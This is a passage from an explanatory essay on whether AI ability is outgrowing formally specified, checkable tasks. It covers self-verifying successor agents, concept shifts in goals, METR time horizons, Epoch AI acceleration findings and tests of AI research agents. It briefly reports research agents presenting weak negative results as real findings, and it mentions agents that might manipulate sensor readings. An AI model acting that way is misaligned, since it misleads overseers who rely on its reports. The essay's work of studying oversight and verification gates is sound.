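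There are some ways around the obstacle. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) cites earlier constructions of an endless series of agents, each able to justify activating the next, whose proving power never falls below a chosen level. It also suggests letting the new agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two that avoid this. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) observes that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility.

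In all these cases, the difficulty is in justifying a claim that the predecessor can already state.

### When a concept splits in two

A change of concepts can turn a specified property into an unspecified one. In Newton's physics, for example, an object has one mass, which is the same at every speed and adds up when objects join. Suppose the developers of the research assistant require its simulations to keep total mass constant. The successor then replaces Newton's physics with Einstein's, which has two quantities that could count as "mass". Rest mass is the same at every speed, while relativistic mass increases with speed and is 1.25 times the rest mass at 60 percent of the speed of light.

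Suppose two lumps, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, collide head-on at that speed and stick together, motionless. The total rest mass rises from 2 to 2.5 kilograms, because the energy of motion has become part of the combined lump's rest mass. The total relativistic mass is 2.5 kilograms both before and after. A correct simulation therefore satisfies the requirement if "mass" means relativistic mass but violates it if "mass" means rest mass.

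The developers' old tests can't show which meaning they intended. At 300 meters per second, the two quantities differ by about half a part in a trillion, so any test at everyday speeds passes under either meaning. If the gate uses rest mass, it will reject correct simulations. The developers had no reason to choose between the two meanings when they wrote the specification, because nobody had yet distinguished them.

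De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studies the same problem for goals. An agent's ontology is the set of states or things in its model of the world. In his example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, in which case the goal no longer determines which states are better.

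De Blanc proposes translating the goal automatically. He looks for a map from new states to old ones, and another in the opposite direction, such that each model can predict the other's behavior as accurately as possible. In a small test, an agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five. The best map his program found was:

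| New position | Old position |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, each with a probability of about one half |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The goal carries over because only the new right-hand end corresponds to the old right-hand end. Other goals would carry over less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand at old position 2, the new middle position would be worth about half as much as new position 2, although nobody had decided that it should be.

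De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it is too slow for large models. His program also found several different maps, and this one was the best from ten runs. More important for verification, "as accurately as possible" is itself a specification of a good translation. He judges the result by whether it agrees with intuition, so the validation relies on people.

Developers can avoid the problem by defining goals in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which a new theory doesn't change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people care about the world and not the sensor readings, which an agent might learn to manipulate. But the approach works well for some properties. The claim that the successor adds 64-bit numbers correctly refers only to its inputs and outputs, so it means the same thing however the successor represents numbers internally.

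### Concepts that carry over

Some concepts about the world are also safe to use. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when a concept in one system's model is guaranteed to have a translation into another's. One of their examples happens to be temperature. Take two well-separated portions of gas in thermal equilibrium. The temperature meets two conditions:

- Mediation: for anyone who knows the temperature, the details of one portion give no further information about the other.
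- Redundancy: either portion alone is enough to work out the temperature.

Now suppose a second system makes the same predictions about the two portions using different concepts, and that those concepts also account for every connection between the portions. They must then contain all the information the portions share. That includes the temperature, so the second system's concepts determine it. They might not determine a concept that lacks redundancy. For example, the second system might use the complete state of the first portion as its only concept, which would leave out anything that can't be inferred from that portion.

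The theorem holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. On this account, de Blanc's agent might keep its goal if the goal referred to temperature rather than to moving atoms, because a quantum model that predicts the gas equally well would contain the temperature in some form.

Agreement on predictions is a demanding condition for an upgrade, since developers want the successor to predict better. Wentworth and Lorell require agreement only about the chosen observations, so the two systems may disagree about everything else. Newton's concept of mass fits this pattern, because Newtonian mechanics and relativity agree closely about slow objects and the concept fails only for fast ones. A property is therefore most likely to survive an upgrade if it concerns things the predecessor already predicts well, and least likely to in the new areas the upgrade opens up.

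Wentworth and Lorell also argue that shared concepts are common in practice. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognize, and researchers have merged different networks. This is good evidence that most everyday concepts will carry over, but weaker evidence about a system that does science no human has done, where people have no concepts of their own to compare with the system's.

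### What greater capability makes easier

More capable systems can also formalize more. People had only an informal idea of what a step-by-step procedure could calculate until Turing and others gave exact definitions in 1936. The theorems on gates depend on those definitions. A successor might similarly define part of what people mean by a useful hypothesis, much as AI already writes good specifications for small programs with known answers. Someone would still have to judge whether the new definition captured what people meant, and this judgment could become the slow step if the successor proposed definitions faster than people could assess them.

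Some safety properties needn't change as the assistant becomes more capable. For example, a specification might require the assistant to stay within its token limit, never alter the program that checks its answers, and halt when an operator sends a stop signal. If the limit, the program and the signal are precisely defined, the same formulas apply to every successor. Proving that a successor satisfies them may get harder, but the number of properties stays fixed.

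A fixed list can cover a smaller share of the danger as capability grows. Suppose a DNA synthesizer refuses every sequence on a list, and the list covers 95 of the 100 dangerous sequences that the predecessor could design. If the successor can design 1,000 and the list still covers only those 95, the share of dangerous sequences outside the specification rises from 5 percent to 90.5 percent, even though the rule is as exact as before and the synthesizer still enforces it. This is probably the most realistic way for the gap to grow where safety is concerned, and it doesn't depend on any theorem of logic.

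Developers can respond by keeping unspecified abilities out of use. If a fixed checker releases only answers that come with valid certificates, even a very strong successor can affect the world only through tasks that somebody has specified, although a certified answer to a dangerous question is still dangerous. Developers would also lose the use of every ability whose results the checker can't verify. In the table at the start of this section, that means 40 of the predecessor's abilities and 90 of the successor's, including its choice of hypotheses. This loss grows with the number of unspecified abilities, even when their share of the total falls.

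## Measurements of whether AI ability is outgrowing checkable tasks

Nobody can directly measure the part of AI ability that no specification covers, because that would require the missing specification. Researchers can compare AI's progress on tasks that a program can score with its progress on tasks that need an expert's judgment. They can also track how quickly tests become too easy and how much it costs to replace them. All of this evidence is indirect, partly because a task with a clear specification can still be slow or expensive to score.

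### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, a model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. METR has people and AI agents attempt the same tasks, then fits a curve to the agents' results. The curve has roughly this form:

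chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t/h)^b]

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, the model's chance of success is one half. For an 80 percent chance, (t/h)^b must equal 1/4, so if h is 8 hours and b is 1, the 80 percent horizon is 2 hours.

A model with a 2-hour horizon has about an even chance of success on 2-hour tasks on average, but its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

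Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have clear success criteria that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

METR updated these measurements on November 20, 2026, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) estimates that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

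### Running out of long tasks

METR needed the new tasks because models had solved most of the old ones. In January, METR (2026) expanded its earlier set to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people 8 hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6 soon solved over 80 percent of the set. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. When a model passes nearly everything, its results fit a wide range of horizons about equally well. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

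High reliability is even harder to measure. METR (2026) points out that if faulty tasks keep every model's score at or below 98 percent, the estimated 99 percent horizon will be zero however capable the models are. Very long horizons are also difficult to interpret. Every task in METR's set is self-contained, but most human projects that last for months involve working with other people, so a model with a three-year horizon on these tasks might not be able to replace someone on a three-year project.

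The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for failed attempts and for tasks that few or no people completed. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every version, but the horizons changed more. If METR's human times were all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be about 12 hours or about 62. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

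### What a new test costs

If METR had two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work. That could easily cost more than a million dollars, not including the cost of designing the tasks.

Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow by a factor of 2^(12/3.6), or about ten, in a year. To keep up, next year's test would need 320-hour tasks. With the same number of tasks and attempts, the human work would take 32,000 hours and cost over $10 million at the same pay rates. Each attempt would take someone eight weeks of full-time work, during which the models would keep improving.

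These costs make ability harder to measure, but a programming task that takes a person 320 hours can still have an exact specification. Developers could run the successor on it and see whether it passed without paying anyone to do the same work. They would lose only the comparison with human time.

Developers sometimes rely on opinion when their tests become too easy for a model. Anthropic had used certain evaluations to rule out some dangerous abilities in earlier models, but Opus 4.6 reached the top of those evaluations. The company then asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could take over the whole job of a junior remote colleague, and they said no. They may well have been right, but outsiders have less reason to trust a company's survey of its own staff than a test they can repeat.

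### Tasks that need judgment

METR's update also included tasks that no program can score, such as designing new evaluations of AI systems and scoring philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report by MIT Technology Review, METR's staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

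Even so, models are improving at designing evaluations. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". A design could be above the bar and still not be useful, so the bar must be lower than usefulness or apply to something else. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish.

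This is fairly good evidence that AI is gaining abilities nobody has formally specified. It doesn't show whether those abilities are growing faster or slower than checkable ones, because nobody knows how to convert a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" into doublings of a time horizon.

OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at 80 percent reliability, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those from Google's. It also finds that the gap is widening.

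The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. Naam's benchmark horizons are estimates converted from scores on a different index, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in more than how easy they are to score. For example, real work depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, and a model may fail because it lacks them. But if the gap is widening, AI ability is growing faster on checkable tasks than on ordinary research work, which is the opposite of what one would expect if AI were outgrowing checkable tasks.

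### Where progress has sped up

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in the speed of progress. Epoch AI, a research group, used four measures:

- its own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score;
- the logarithm of METR's 50 percent time horizon;
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks;
- an index built from WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems.

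Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date. A flexible curve can fit past data well and still predict badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to early results and tested it on later ones. They then added one more result to the early set and repeated the process. They mainly compared the curves' prediction errors over the six months after the last fitted result.

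Progress had sped up on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit used two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fit almost as well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than of how fast it is now. Developers made several changes at about the same time, including heavier use of reinforcement learning, so the data can't show which one caused the speedup.

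Progress sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics. Epoch AI notes that companies have deliberately targeted these areas, and that answers there are easy to check automatically, which suits reinforcement learning. It cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

The study can't test that possibility, because none of its four measures covers such tasks. WeirdML didn't show the acceleration, even though it is also scored automatically, by a program that calculates how accurate each model's code is. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a change. If the training explanation is right, easy checking isn't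 enough for fast progress, and developers also have to train for that kind of task.

### Scores that rank systems without showing the distance between them

All these comparisons rely on scores, which can rank two systems correctly without showing how much better one is. Suppose three models have horizons of 1, 4 and 16 hours. The step from 4 to 16 is four times as large as the step from 1 to 4 when measured in hours, but the two steps are equal when measured in doublings. Both scales rank the models identically, and no experiment has shown that either measures ability itself.

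*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) shows that doublings of task length are not equal steps in difficulty either. Fithian used results from 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks to estimate how difficult tasks of each length are for AI. Difficulty hardly changes for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, then rises steadily with each doubling. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

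Indexes that combine benchmarks have a similar problem. Epoch AI's mathematics index assumes that a model's chance of answering a question correctly follows a particular S-shaped curve as its ability increases relative to the question's difficulty. On a standard version of that curve, scores of 27, 50 and 88 percent correspond to abilities of −1, 0 and 2, so the second gap in ability is twice the first. A different curve could fit the scores about as well but give different gaps.

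The choice of benchmarks can also make progress appear to speed up when it hasn't. People design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, and drop them when every model does well. If new benchmarks separate similar models more finely than the old ones did, progress can look faster than it is. This could have affected several of Epoch AI's measures at once, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent findings would be.

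The problem is especially serious for claims about shares. In the made-up example below, a successor improves at both checkable tasks and tasks that need judgment. The last two rows show the judgment scores squared, which keeps the two systems in the same order.

| System and scale | Checkable ability | Ability that needs judging | Share that needs judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 10 | 10 | 50% |
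| Successor | 30 | 20 | 40% |
| Predecessor, judgment scores squared | 10 | 100 | 91% |
| Successor, judgment scores squared | 30 | 400 | 93% |

The unspecified share of ability falls on one scale and rises on the other. Without a reason to prefer one scale, nobody can say whether that share is growing, even if every ranking is correct. Physicists solved a similar problem with temperature by developing a theory that explained what equal steps in temperature are, but there is no such theory of reasoning ability yet.

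A ranking is enough for some decisions. If a successor does better than its predecessor on every task a lab cares about, the lab doesn't need to know how much better. It needs to know the size of the differences when the successor is better at some tasks and worse at others, or when the lab wants to compare the growth of two kinds of ability.

### Tests of AI research with and without a score

Many tests of whether AI can do AI research give an agent a number to improve. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites several in which agents have beaten human experts, for example at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using a weaker model to train a stronger one. In such tests, a program can check whether the agent has beaten the best human result.

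Other parts of research have no score for an agent to raise. Kirgis and colleagues mention choosing which hypotheses to consider, deciding what evidence would answer the question, and recognizing that an approach has failed and it is time to start again.

To test these abilities, agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 were given the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model calls, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would any conference submission.

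The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed research directions much like the researchers' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. They presented these weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and finished with more than half of the money for model calls unspent.

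These verdicts come from people who knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Reviewers also often disagree. Two NeurIPS committees judging the same papers reached different decisions on about a quarter of them. A narrow rejection would therefore be weak evidence, but these weren't narrow, and the authors were confident in them. Repeating one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model produced nearly all the same failures. Two research questions are still a very small sample, and developers have released stronger models since.

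The agents' failure had more than one cause. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to get AI reviews of their drafts, and those reviews raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. Across dozens of rounds, the agent's own reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents had useful criticism even though nobody had formally defined a good paper, but they mostly added caveats to their drafts and rarely changed the research.

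In these papers, agents beat people when they had a score to improve, but failed when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. The lack of a score may not be the only reason they failed, because the open-ended projects also required more original ideas. A lab that tested its AI research assistant only on scored tasks would still have missed most of the weaknesses reported in these papers.

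### Which explanation fits best

Measurements mostly show that models are stronger on tasks that can be checked automatically than on tasks that can't, the opposite of what one would expect if AI ability were outgrowing checkable tasks. Models match skilled people on METR's coding tasks but not at scoring philosophical arguments, and they completed the engineering in Kirgis and colleagues' projects but not the research. However, these measurements would miss an ability that nobody had thought to test.

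The cost of building tests is a good explanation for METR's shortage of long tasks, and more money would help. But cost doesn't explain the models' weaker results on tasks that need judgment, because those results come from tests that METR and Kirgis et al. built.

The best-supported explanation is that training favors tasks that programs can check. Reinforcement learning needs a reward for each attempt, and a program can supply millions of rewards for code or mathematics, while an expert might take days to review one paper. Results on WeirdML suggest that progress is fastest specifically on the checkable tasks that developers have chosen to train for. None of these studies tested the explanation directly by training similar models with different kinds of reward.

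If it is right, a gate that relies on benchmark scores will measure the abilities that training improves most and will tend to overestimate the rest of the upgrade. The share of AI abilities that lack a formal specification may even be falling, while judgment makes up more of the work that people still have to do themselves. Those abilities would then matter more to a lab that wants to automate research, even if their share hadn't grown.

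None of these studies weights abilities by the harm they could cause, so they provide almost no evidence on the share that matters most for safety. Researchers could learn more about ability alone by testing several generations of models on pairs of tasks that take people equally long. A program would score one task in each pair, and experts who don't know whether a person or a model did the work would score the other. Counting the tasks each model passed would avoid the need for a scale of ability, but the result would still depend on which tasks the researchers chose.
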